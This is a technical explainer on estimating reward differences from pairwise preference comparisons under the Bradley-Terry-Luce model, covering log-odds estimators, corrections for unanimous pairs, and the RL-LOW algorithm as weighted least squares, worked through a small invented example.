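# Estimating action rewards in each state from pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

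## States, actions, recorded comparisons and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Developers use these methods when nobody can write a formula for success, such as what makes an answer helpful or a refusal polite. Much of the feedback consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. A statistical model then converts these comparisons into a number for each answer, called its reward. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

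Developers use the estimated rewards to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe for this method, known as RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns an estimated reward. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher estimated rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step. RLHF is now only one part of a longer process called post-training, but Bradley-Terry reward models are still the most common kind.

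In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation, an action is one possible choice in it, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. With language models, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. Prompts come from a fixed collection and don't depend on earlier responses, so each one poses a separate one-step decision. This setting is called a contextual bandit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from it because it matches the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose annotators ranked only responses to the current prompt.

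### What the dataset records

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Each entry in the dataset consists of a state s (here, the prompt), two actions (the two answers), and a label σ that equals 1 if the second action won and 0 if the first did.

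Suppose there are n entries in all. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, condense them into two numbers for each pair of actions in each state. ("Offline" means that the algorithm works from records that already exist and cannot ask for new ones.) In slightly adapted notation, the two numbers are the comparison count and the success rate:

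n_s(i,j) = the number of entries that compare actions i and j in state s

B_s(i,j) = (the number of those entries that i won) / n_s(i,j)

The success rate for j against i is 1 − B_s(i,j). If nobody compared the pair, the count is zero and the success rate is meaningless. Chen and Tan work with the proportion N, which is the count divided by n. They number the two actions 0 and 1 in the formula for the label but 1 and 2 in the formula for the success rate, so anyone implementing their method should check which action the label marks as preferred. A flipped label reverses the sign of every estimated difference.

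The running example here is an invented dataset with one state and three actions.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the lower-numbered action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 73 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 62 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

So n is 210, and the proportion for actions 1 and 3 is 10/210, or about 0.05.

If the labels are independent and follow the BTL model, these six numbers (three counts and three rates) contain all the information about the rewards in the 210 labels. They omit the order of the labels and the identity of the annotators, which is harmless only if all the annotators judge by the same rewards.

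Counts of 100 are high for a language-model dataset. Zhu and colleagues describe how InstructGPT's annotators ranked K responses to a prompt at once, and its developers split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. One ranking of nine responses therefore yields 36 pairs, each with a count of 1 and a success rate of 0 or 1.

### The formula and where it came from

Write r_s(i) for the reward of action i in state s, a number that nobody observes. The BTL model assumes that

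P(i beats j in state s) = exp(r_s(i)) / [exp(r_s(i)) + exp(r_s(j))].

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r_s(i)) gives an equivalent form in which only the difference appears:

P(i beats j in state s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_s(i) − r_s(j)))].

The function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0, so two actions with equal rewards each win half the time. An action whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The curve flattens after that, so a difference of 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

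Solving for the difference gives the relation on which every estimate from success rates depends. If p is the probability that i beats j, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = r_s(i) − r_s(j).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Since reward differences add up along a chain of actions, the odds of 1 beating 3 equal the odds of 1 beating 2 times the odds of 2 beating 3. The statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this rule in 1955. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations, including his.

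In the running example, the two well-measured pairs have odds of 73/27 = 2.70 and 62/38 = 1.63. Their product is 4.41, which means that action 1 should beat action 3 about 82% of the time. In the direct comparisons, action 1 won only six of the ten. Even if the true rate were 82%, six or fewer wins would occur by chance about one time in ten. The direct and indirect estimates still differ, so an estimation method has to weight them.

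The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the model for chess in 1929 (Hamilton and colleagues give the year as 1928). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from his Choice Axiom, which implies that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what other options are available. The model entered modern RLHF in 2017, when *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues) applied it to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behavior. The paper compared reward differences to differences in Elo chess ratings; on the usual Elo scale, one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao formulated the problem theoretically, prompt by prompt, in 2023. Chen and Tan used that formulation in a paper accepted for oral presentation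 at AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference, and the table above uses their counts and success rates.

The choice of the sigmoid is partly a convention. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. It is harder to say what happens when preferences violate the assumptions that both models share.

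### What the labels cannot settle

Suppose the three rewards in the running example were 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 10 to each gives 11.5, 10.5 and 10, which leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted probabilities, unchanged. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets of rewards. The added constant can also differ from state to state, here from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. An estimated reward of 3 is therefore not evidence that an answer is good, since it might only be the best of a bad set.

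Analysts remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by fixing one action's reward at zero or by making the rewards in a state sum to zero. The second convention turns rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 into 0.83, −0.17 and −0.67. The choice of convention doesn't change which action has the highest reward. Even the differences between rewards can be recovered only if comparisons connect the actions, directly or through other actions.

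The unit of reward is also a convention. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can divide all the rewards by a number called the temperature before putting them into the formula. A higher temperature means noisier labels. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time at temperature 1 but only 62% at temperature 2. An analyst who sees the 62% and assumes a temperature of 1, as Zhu and colleagues and nearly everyone else do, will estimate a difference of 0.5. One cannot tell from the data whether the answers are closer together or the annotators less careful, because doubling the temperature and all the rewards together changes no probability.

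So a reward difference of 1 means only that these annotators prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. Careful and hurried annotators can rank the same answers in the same order but produce estimates of different sizes. A large difference also does not imply that the choice is important. If annotators agree almost unanimously about a trivial formatting error but split almost evenly on medical advice, the model will assign the larger difference to the formatting.

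### Unrelated actions and linear rewards

The simplest assumption, called the tabular case, is that each action in each state has its own reward, unrelated to the others. Comparisons on one prompt then give no information about the rewards on another. With S states and A actions in each, there are S(A − 1) reward differences to estimate, because the rewards in each state are determined only up to an additive constant. The running example has three success rates but only two unknown differences, so the success rates can be inconsistent with each other.

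That assumption is hopeless for a chatbot, which meets prompts that no annotator has seen. Zhu and colleagues and Chen and Tan therefore use linear rewards:

r_s(i) = ⟨φ(s,i), θ⟩.

φ(s,i) is a known list of d numbers, called features, that describe action i in state s. θ is a list of d unknown weights, and the angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In a language model, the features typically come from the network's final internal layer. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several models, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. The same weights apply in every state, so a comparison of two answers about cooking can change the estimated rewards of answers about tax.

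Under this assumption, the log-odds for a pair equal ⟨φ(s,i) − φ(s,j), θ⟩. Estimating the weights θ is therefore a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference between the two actions' features as its input. Unrelated actions are a special case in which each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others. The theory also treats the features as fixed, whereas InstructGPT's developers could keep adjusting them while training the reward model.

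If rewards are linear and the feature differences between compared answers span all d dimensions, the labels can determine all d weights. The formula then assigns reward levels that look comparable across prompts, even though no annotator compared answers to different prompts. These levels are only valid if the same weights apply to every prompt. Some weights can remain undetermined. For example, a feature that has the same value for every answer to a given prompt cancels out of each reward difference, so the comparisons can't determine its weight. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. With unrelated actions in a single state, this is the convention that the actions' rewards sum to zero.

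### The gap and simple regret

Most users of the estimates want to know which action is best, and care about the other rewards only so far as they help to find it. Two definitions capture this. The gap of action i in state s is the reward of the best action there minus the reward of i:

Δ_s(i) = max_j r_s(j) − r_s(i).

With rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the gaps are 0, 1 and 1.5. Simple regret is the average gap of the actions that an algorithm picks as best. The average runs over states drawn from a distribution ρ, which describes how often each prompt comes up:

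R_n = average over s of [r_s(best action) − r_s(action estimated best)].

Constants added to the rewards cancel in simple regret, so it is well defined even though the reward levels are not. Its unit is still the arbitrary unit of the rewards, so a regret of 0.1 is measured in log-odds.

A simulation by Chen and Tan has two states, which come up 40% and 60% of the time. Each state has ten actions, and their reward gaps from the best action rise in steps of 0.05. An algorithm that picks the best action in the 40% state and the third best in the other has a simple regret of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. This mistake adds little regret and is easy to make, because the best action beats the second best only about 51% of the time.

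Simple regret assumes a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. In practice, RLHF adjusts a language model gradually and keeps it close to its starting point. Zhu and colleagues list a theory of this full procedure as an open problem.

### Immediate reward or long-run value

When actions lead to new states, a preference label can mean either that the chosen action brings the larger immediate gain or that it leads to a better outcome. In a chess position, for example, one move may win a knight at once while a quiet move forces checkmate five moves later. An annotator who judges the immediate gain prefers the capture, and one who judges where the moves lead prefers the quiet move. This ambiguity doesn't arise when annotators compare single responses to a single prompt, because nothing happens after the response.

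Zhu and colleagues use the long-run meaning for comparisons of actions in problems with several steps. They keep the BTL formula but replace the reward r_s(i) with the optimal action value Q*(s,i), which is the total expected reward from taking action i in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. The estimates are computed from the counts in the same way, but they are used differently. If the labels reflect long-run value, the optimal policy takes the highest-scoring action in each state, without further planning. If they reflect immediate reward, finding the optimal policy also requires working out which states each action leads to and adding up the rewards along the way. Adding up long-run values would count the same future rewards several times.

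In their extension to several steps, Chen and Tan treat the estimates as immediate rewards and assume that the transitions between states are known. They argue that this assumption suits language models, where adding "Paris" to "The capital of France is" always leads to the same next state.

Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), observe that long-run labels are demanding because the expert has to know how things will turn out. Short-term preferences are easier to give but hard to optimize, since each holds only for its own state. Similarly, in a conversation with several turns, a reply that asks a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer and still lead to a better result. An annotator's label alone is not enough to determine whether they were judging the immediate reply or the eventual result.

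Comparing whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) avoids the ambiguity because the annotator sees what followed. The BTL formula then applies to each trajectory's total reward. However, each label covers many actions and does not show which of them led to the preference.

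## From a pair's success rate to a reward difference

Take one pair of actions in one state, and let n be the number of times annotators compared them. (This is the pair's own count, n_s(i,j), instead of the total for the dataset.) Under the BTL model, each comparison is like a flip of the same weighted coin. Action i wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_s(i) − r_s(j) is the reward difference. If the comparisons are independent, the number of wins W follows the binomial distribution:

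P(W = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

The success rate B = W/n has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. When the true difference is 1, p is 0.731, and the success rate over 100 comparisons has a standard deviation of 0.044. Anything from about 64 to 82 wins would be unsurprising.

Labels can be dependent even when the model describes the average annotator well. This can happen, for example, when a few people supply all the labels for a pair and each tends to repeat their earlier verdict. If each person gives m labels, and any two labels from the same person have correlation c, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. With 20 labels per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 100 labels carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. The formulas below assume independent labels, as do Chen and Tan's proofs.

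### The log-odds and their error

Under the model, the log-odds of p equal d. The natural estimate of the reward difference puts the success rate in place of p:

estimated difference = log(B / (1 − B)) = log(wins / losses).

To find its error, write g(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) and expand g around p:

g(B) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)(B − p) + ½ g″(p)(B − p)²,

where g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) and g″(p) = (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²).

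The variance comes from the linear term. It is the variance of B times the square of the slope, [p(1 − p)/n] × [1/(p(1 − p))]², which simplifies to

variance ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this calculation the delta method. The linear term is zero on average, so the bias comes from the quadratic term, which is half of g″(p) times the variance of B:

bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)).

*Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* (2017) gives an equivalent formula for the bias, written in terms of the log-odds. For a true difference of 1, the two formulas give these values:

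| Comparisons of the pair | Standard error of the log-odds | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With ten comparisons it is nearly as large as the difference itself.

The bias exists because the log-odds curve gets steeper towards the ends. With 73 wins in 100, the log-odds are 0.99. Ten more wins would raise them by 0.59, but ten fewer would lower them by only 0.46. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel, and the average estimate is too far from zero. This hardly matters for a single pair, since at ten comparisons the bias is about a sixth of the standard error. It matters more when averaging over thousands of pairs, which shrinks the random errors but not the bias.

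Since p is unknown, analysts use the success rate in its place, which turns the variance into a formula that needs only the two tallies:

variance ≈ 1/wins + 1/losses.

The rarer outcome contributes most of this sum. For a pair with 98 wins and 2 losses, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.71, the same as with only ten comparisons at a true difference of 1. The success rate itself is most uncertain near one half, so a near-unanimous pair gives a precise estimate of the success rate but not of the reward difference.

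The usual significance test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, can therefore make a more lopsided record look like weaker evidence of a difference. *Location-adjusted Wald statistics* gives an example with 32 trials. The estimated log-odds are 3.74 standard errors above zero with 29 successes, but only 3.38 with 31.

### The running example

The same formulas give these results for the three pairs in the running example:

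| Pair | Wins and losses | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73 and 27 | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 3 | 62 and 38 | 0.490 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 and 4 | 0.405 | 0.65 |

The estimate plus or minus two standard errors gives a rough 95% range. For actions 1 and 2, the range is about 0.5 to 1.4, so action 1 is almost certainly better. For actions 1 and 3, it is about −0.9 to 1.7, which contains 1.48, the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. Based on the direct comparisons alone, action 1 might beat action 3 anywhere from 30% to 84% of the time. Weighted least squares, the subject of the next section, combines this direct evidence with the indirect evidence from the other two pairs.

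### When one action wins every time

If action i won all n comparisons, the estimate is log(n/0), which is infinite, and if it lost them all, the estimate is minus infinity. When the true reward difference is 1, the better action wins all ten of ten comparisons with probability 0.731^10, or about 4%. When the difference is 3, that probability is 62%. A single comparison always gives an infinite estimate, and in a dataset like InstructGPT's, each pair is compared only once.

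Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, uses the example of a player who wins five games in a row. Glickman observes that the infinite estimate describes the likelihood correctly, but that five games can't justify predicting that the opponent will never win.

Software can report a finite estimate when the correct value is infinite. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted the BTL model to basketball results from a period in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. The team's correct ability estimate was minus infinity, but a standard routine in the statistics package R reported −19.24, with a standard error of 845 and no warning.

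Throwing out the unanimous pairs doesn't work either, because it removes the pairs with the clearest preferences. It also limits the estimates that remain. With ten comparisons per pair, the largest finite estimate is log(9/1) = 2.20, so if the true difference is 3, every remaining estimate is too low.

So an analyst has to add something that the labels don't contain. With only two actions, the choice of remedy doesn't affect which one ranks higher, because none of the remedies below changes the sign of the estimate. The choice matters once the estimate is added to others.

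### Clipping with a known bound

Chen and Tan assume that every reward lies between −L and L, for a known L. Two rewards then differ by at most 2L, so every true success probability lies between 1/(1 + exp(2L)) and exp(2L)/(1 + exp(2L)). Their algorithm moves any success rate outside this range to the nearer end before taking log-odds, so the estimated reward difference always lies between −2L and 2L.

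With L = 1, the permitted range is 0.12 to 0.88. The running example's success rates all fall inside it, so clipping leaves them unchanged. One win in one comparison gives a success rate of 1. Clipping lowers this to 0.88, so the estimated reward difference is 2.

When one action wins every comparison, the estimated reward difference is 2L, whether there was one comparison or a thousand. The labels determine only the sign of this estimate, and its size comes entirely from the assumed L. The method therefore needs an L that is not too large. With L = 5, a single win gives an estimated difference of 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

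Setting L too small causes a different error that more data can't fix. For example, if the true difference is 3 and L is 1, the estimate can never exceed 2.

A suitable L is hard to work out from the answers alone, because the unit of reward depends on how consistently the annotators judge. A pilot study might help. If annotators compared an excellent answer with a terrible one many times and the terrible one won 2% of the time, the reward difference would be about 3.9, and an L of 2 would just cover it. But that L is large enough only if no other pair in the dataset is more lopsided.

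Chen and Tan's error bounds also loosen quickly as L grows. They bound the bias of a clipped estimate by 3(1 + exp(2L))^4/√n, where n is again the number of times the pair was compared. Raising L from 1 to 2 makes this bound about 1,900 times larger. Even at L = 1 the bound is extremely loose. The estimate and the true difference both lie between −2 and 2, so the bias can't exceed 4, but the bound only drops below 4 after about 14 million comparisons of the pair. With ten comparisons and a true difference of 1, an exact calculation gives a bias of 0.05. Chen and Tan use the bound to prove how errors shrink as the dataset grows, and it is good enough for that, but it is too loose to estimate the error in a particular dataset.

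Their simulation doesn't show how sensitive the method is to L, because they don't report the value they used. All the rewards in the simulation lie between 0.55 and 1, so L = 1 would have been valid. That value would have allowed reward differences of up to 2, more than four times the largest difference in the simulation.

### Half a win for each side

The oldest remedy adds half a win to each action's tally:

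estimated difference = log((wins + ½) / (losses + ½)).

*On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces the correction of adding one half to both the win and loss counts to papers by Haldane in 1955 and Anscombe in 1956. With this correction, one win in one comparison gives an estimated reward difference of log(1.5/0.5) = log 3, or about 1.10. Ten wins in ten give log 21, or 3.04, and a hundred in a hundred give 5.30. Unlike a clipped estimate, the corrected estimate keeps growing as the unanimous record gets longer, and it requires no chosen bound.

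Adding a small constant a to both tallies changes the log-odds by roughly a/(np) − a/(n(1 − p)), which equals −a(2p − 1)/(n p(1 − p)). The constant is set to one half because this change then exactly cancels the bias formula. Kosmidis notes that the remaining bias is of order 1/n². With ten comparisons and a true difference of 1, the corrected estimate averages 1.001.

The half-win correction can't remove the bias completely. No estimate from a fixed number of comparisons can, because the average of any such estimate is a polynomial in p and the log-odds are not. With a single comparison and a true reward difference of 1, the half-win estimate is either 1.10 or −1.10 and averages 0.51.

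The standard error needs the same adjustment. *Slamming the sham* (2019), which reanalyzes medical trials, uses the square root of 1/(wins + ½) + 1/(losses + ½). For one win in one comparison, the estimate is 1.10 with a standard error of 1.63. An error this large reasonably reflects how little information one label provides, but the formula is a large-sample approximation, so its exact value is unreliable at n = 1.

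Some analysts add the half only when a count is zero. According to *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019), this is the standard approach when combining medical trials. *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression* (1985) compared the two approaches on small tables of trial results and found that always adding the half usually gives lower bias and error. The same holds for one pair with ten comparisons and a true difference of 1. Always adding the half gives an average estimate of 1.00, while adding it only for zeros gives 1.13 because the samples without a zero keep their bias.

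Kosmidis objects to constant corrections for two reasons. First, no single constant removes the bias in every model, so the half that suits one pair may not suit a model with shared features. Second, the estimate depends on how the analyst groups the data. For actions 1 and 2 in the running example, adding half a win to each side of the total gives log(73.5/27.5) = 0.98. If the same 100 labels sit in ten batches of ten, and the analyst corrects each batch before adding them up, each side gains five wins and the estimate falls to 0.89. If each label has its own row, each side gains 50 wins and the estimate is 0.47. The correction belongs on the pair's total, but it is easy to apply it to each row by mistake because preference datasets usually have one row per label.

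### Priors

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the difference before seeing any labels. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets out a convenient family for a single pair, in which the prior density of p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(a−1). After the labels come in, the most probable log-odds are

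log((wins + a) / (losses + a)).

So a prior from this family has the same effect as adding *a* wins to each side. Setting *a* = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, which produces exactly the half-win correction. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the general form of this prior, for models with features, always gives finite estimates. Setting *a* = 1 treats every value of *p* as equally likely beforehand, so one win in one comparison gives log 2, or 0.69. Setting *a* = 0 treats all log-odds as equally likely and gives back the raw, possibly infinite estimate. This is called the Haldane prior, even though Haldane's correction adds a half.

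The formula above uses the most probable value of the log-odds. If we used the most probable value of p instead, one win under the a = 1 prior would give p = 1, and the estimated reward difference would again be infinite.

Other priors work on the rewards directly. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) assumes that each competitor's chance of beating an average opponent is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to giving each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against that opponent. For two actions and one real comparison, the estimated reward difference is 1.06. A normal prior centered on zero is also common, but the estimate then depends largely on the prior's width. One win gives an estimated difference of 0.40 if the prior on the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and 1.04 if the standard deviation is 2.

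The next table compares four of these remedies. The last three columns give exact values for ten comparisons. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Remedy | One win in one | Ten wins in ten | Average estimate, true difference 1 | Typical error, true difference 1 | Average estimate, true difference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, L = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
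| Clipping, L = 5 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 6.93 |
| Half a win each | 1.10 | 3.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.53 |
| One win each | 0.69 | 2.40 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 2.05 |

Clipping with L = 1 works well when the true difference is 1, because the bound is correct and tight, but badly when it is 3, because the bound is false. With L = 5 the bound is correct in both cases, but the estimates are poor because ten wins in ten are treated as a difference of 10. Samples with ten wins in ten occur about 4% of the time at a true difference of 1 and 62% at 3. Adding a whole win biases the estimates towards zero, but at a true difference of 1 it still gives the smallest typical error, because it reduces random variation by more than enough to offset the bias. At a true difference of 3 the bias causes a large error, though this shrinks as comparisons accumulate, unlike the error from a false bound.

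### How much one win should count

Glickman suggests choosing the number of added wins, δ, by asking a question about prediction. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known about them, how likely is A to win again? With δ wins added to each side, the model's answer is

q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ).

After one comparison, adding half a win to each side gives the winner an estimated success rate of q = 0.75, and adding a whole win to each gives 0.67. Both may be far too high for comparisons between two answers from the same language model. If the better answer in every pair wins 60% of the time, and nobody knows beforehand which one it is, the winner of the first comparison also wins the second with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Getting q = 0.52 requires adding δ = 12 wins to each side, and a single label then moves the estimated reward difference by only log(13/12) = 0.08.

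That is far from 1.10, and the two numbers serve different purposes. The half-win correction keeps the average estimate for a given pair close to the truth if annotators compare it often enough. The twelve-win version gives the best prediction across many similar pairs, but it would badly underestimate the occasional pair with a large difference. The half-win correction has very little effect when counts are large. It changes the running example's three log-odds from 0.995, 0.490 and 0.405 to 0.983, 0.485 and 0.368. Adding twelve wins would still have a noticeable effect at 100 comparisons, reducing the first estimate to 0.78.

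With many pairs, the data can help to choose δ. Glickman recommends cross-validation, which means fitting the rewards to part of the comparisons with each of several values of δ and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. Glickman warns that very small or very lopsided datasets may not hold enough information to make that choice reliably.

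## Combining success rates across pairs by weighted least squares

The running example gives two estimates of the reward difference between actions 1 and 3: 0.405 from their ten direct comparisons, and 0.995 + 0.490 = 1.484 (before rounding) from the comparisons through action 2. The plain average is 0.945, but it gives the ten direct comparisons as much influence as the two hundred through action 2.

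A better average gives more weight to the less variable estimate. Suppose for now that the log-odds from n comparisons have a variance proportional to 1/n. In those units the direct estimate has a variance of 1/10. The indirect estimate has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, because the variances of independent estimates add up. The average with the smallest variance weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Here the precisions are 10 and 50:

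(10 × 0.405 + 50 × 1.484) / 60 = 1.304.

At a difference of 1.304, action 1 beats action 3 about 79% of the time.

This calculation is harder with more actions. If annotators have compared every pair among ten actions, there are 109,601 routes from one action to another that visit no action twice. Many of these routes share pairs, so their estimates are not independent. Weighting each estimate by its precision would count the shared labels several times.

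### The RL-LOW algorithm

Chen and Tan solve this problem with an algorithm called RL-LOW, short for "reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights". It has six steps:

1. Count the comparisons of each pair of actions in each state.
2. Compute the success rate of each compared pair.
3. Clip each success rate to the range that the bound L on the rewards allows.
4. For each reward difference to be estimated, compute a set of weights, one for every compared pair in the dataset.
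5. Multiply each pair's clipped log-odds by its weight and add up the products. The sum is the estimated reward difference.
6. In each state, choose an action whose estimated difference from every other action is zero or more, and break ties at random.

In the running example, the weights for the difference between actions 1 and 3 are 5/6 on the pair (1,2), 5/6 on (2,3) and 1/6 on (1,3). They give 5/6 × 0.995 + 5/6 × 0.490 + 1/6 × 0.405 = 1.304, as before.

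With linear rewards, the estimate for one state can also use comparisons from other states. Suppose answers have two features, whether they cite a source and whether they are concise. Annotators made 100 comparisons of two cooking answers that differ only in the first feature, 100 of two travel answers that differ only in the second, and ten of two tax answers, one of which is better on both. If the log-odds are again 0.995, 0.490 and 0.405, the estimated difference in reward between the tax answers is also 1.304, with five-sixths of the weight on the cooking and travel comparisons. Using them makes the estimate much more precise if the features matter equally in all three subjects, but introduces error if they don't.

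### Deriving the weights

Number the compared pairs in all states with a single index e. For each pair, let n_e be its count, y_e its clipped log-odds and x_e the difference between its two actions' feature vectors. Let z be the feature difference for the two actions of interest, so that their reward difference is ⟨z, θ⟩. The weights u_e must satisfy

Σ u_e x_e = z.

This condition makes the answer correct when the log-odds contain no errors, because Σ u_e ⟨x_e, θ⟩ then equals ⟨z, θ⟩. Such weights exist as long as the comparisons tie the two actions together, directly or indirectly. There are usually many sets of them. Chen and Tan choose the set that minimizes

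Σ u_e² / n_e.

If each log-odds has a variance proportional to 1/n_e, this sum is proportional to the variance of the estimate. Squaring the weights penalizes reliance on a single pair, and dividing by the count makes that penalty smaller for pairs with many comparisons. (Chen and Tan divide by proportions instead of counts, which multiplies the sum by n and leaves the best weights unchanged.)

A Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a set of ordinary equations. Let λ be a vector with one entry for each feature, and write

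Σ u_e²/n_e + λᵀ(z − Σ u_e x_e).

Setting the derivative with respect to each u_e to zero gives 2u_e/n_e = λᵀx_e, so u_e = ½ n_e x_eᵀλ. Substituting this into the constraint gives ½Vλ = z, where

V = Σ n_e x_e x_eᵀ.

Therefore λ = 2V⁻¹z, and the weights are

u_e = n_e x_eᵀ V⁻¹ z.

Chen and Tan print λ with a minus sign in their appendix, but their formula for the weights is correct. If the comparisons don't cover some directions in feature space, V has no ordinary inverse, so Chen and Tan work only in the directions that the compared pairs span. The smallest possible value of the sum is zᵀV⁻¹z, which measures how uncertain the estimated difference is.

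### One regression for every pair

The weights are "locally optimal" because each reward difference has its own set, and Chen and Tan describe this as a novelty of their design. But all these sets come from one familiar calculation. Multiplying the weights by the log-odds and adding up gives

Σ u_e y_e = zᵀ V⁻¹ Σ n_e x_e y_e = ⟨z, θ̂⟩, where θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ n_e x_e y_e.

The vector θ̂ doesn't depend on z. It is the weighted least squares solution, the θ that minimizes

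Σ n_e (y_e − ⟨x_e, θ⟩)².

So RL-LOW fits one linear regression to the clipped log-odds, weighted by the comparison counts n_e, and computes every reward difference from the fit. The Gauss-Markov theorem explains why the two approaches agree. When independent observations have variances proportional to 1/n_e, weighted least squares gives the unbiased linear estimate with the smallest variance for every reward difference.

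The regression is also why the sixth step never fails. The raw log-odds can form a cycle. If action 3 had won six of its ten direct comparisons with action 1, the success rates would favor 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and no action would be at least as good as both others. The fitted differences can't form a cycle, because each is the difference between two numbers, ⟨φ(s,i), θ̂⟩ and ⟨φ(s,j), θ̂⟩. The difference from 1 to 2 plus the one from 2 to 3 therefore equals the one from 1 to 3, and the action with the highest number has no negative difference. Chen and Tan prove this by adding up the weights. In the altered example, the fit gives differences of 0.84 between 1 and 2, 0.33 between 2 and 3, and 1.17 between 1 and 3, so the algorithm chooses action 1.

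The method also takes the same amount of computation as a regression. Chen and Tan give its running time as O(SAd + nd² + d³) for S states, A actions per state, d features and n labels. Building V takes nd² steps, inverting it takes d³, and scoring every action takes SAd. Labels on the same pair share a feature difference, so n in the nd² term can count distinct pairs instead of labels. With 100,000 pairs and the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 model, that term is about 59 billion multiplications, a small job for a modern computer.

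The formula greatly overstates the computation needed when actions are unrelated. Ten thousand prompts with four answers each would require 40,000 features, so d³ would be 64 trillion. But no comparison joins answers to different prompts, so the problem splits into 10,000 separate fits with four rewards each.

### The comparison graph as a circuit

When actions are unrelated, the feature difference for a pair has a 1 for one action, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. V then has a simple form. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that involve an action, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the count for a pair. In the running example it is

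| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 110 | −100 | −10 |
| Action 2 | −100 | 200 | −100 |
| Action 3 | −10 | −100 | 110 |

Mathematicians call this matrix the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which the actions are points and each compared pair is a line weighted by its count. Every row sums to zero because adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing. Fixing r(3) at zero removes the ambiguity and leaves two equations:

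110 r(1) − 100 r(2) = 100 × 0.995 + 10 × 0.405 = 103.5

−100 r(1) + 200 r(2) = −100 × 0.995 + 100 × 0.490 = −50.5

The solution is r(1) = 1.304 and r(2) = 0.400. If the rewards sum to zero instead, they are 0.736, −0.168 and −0.568.

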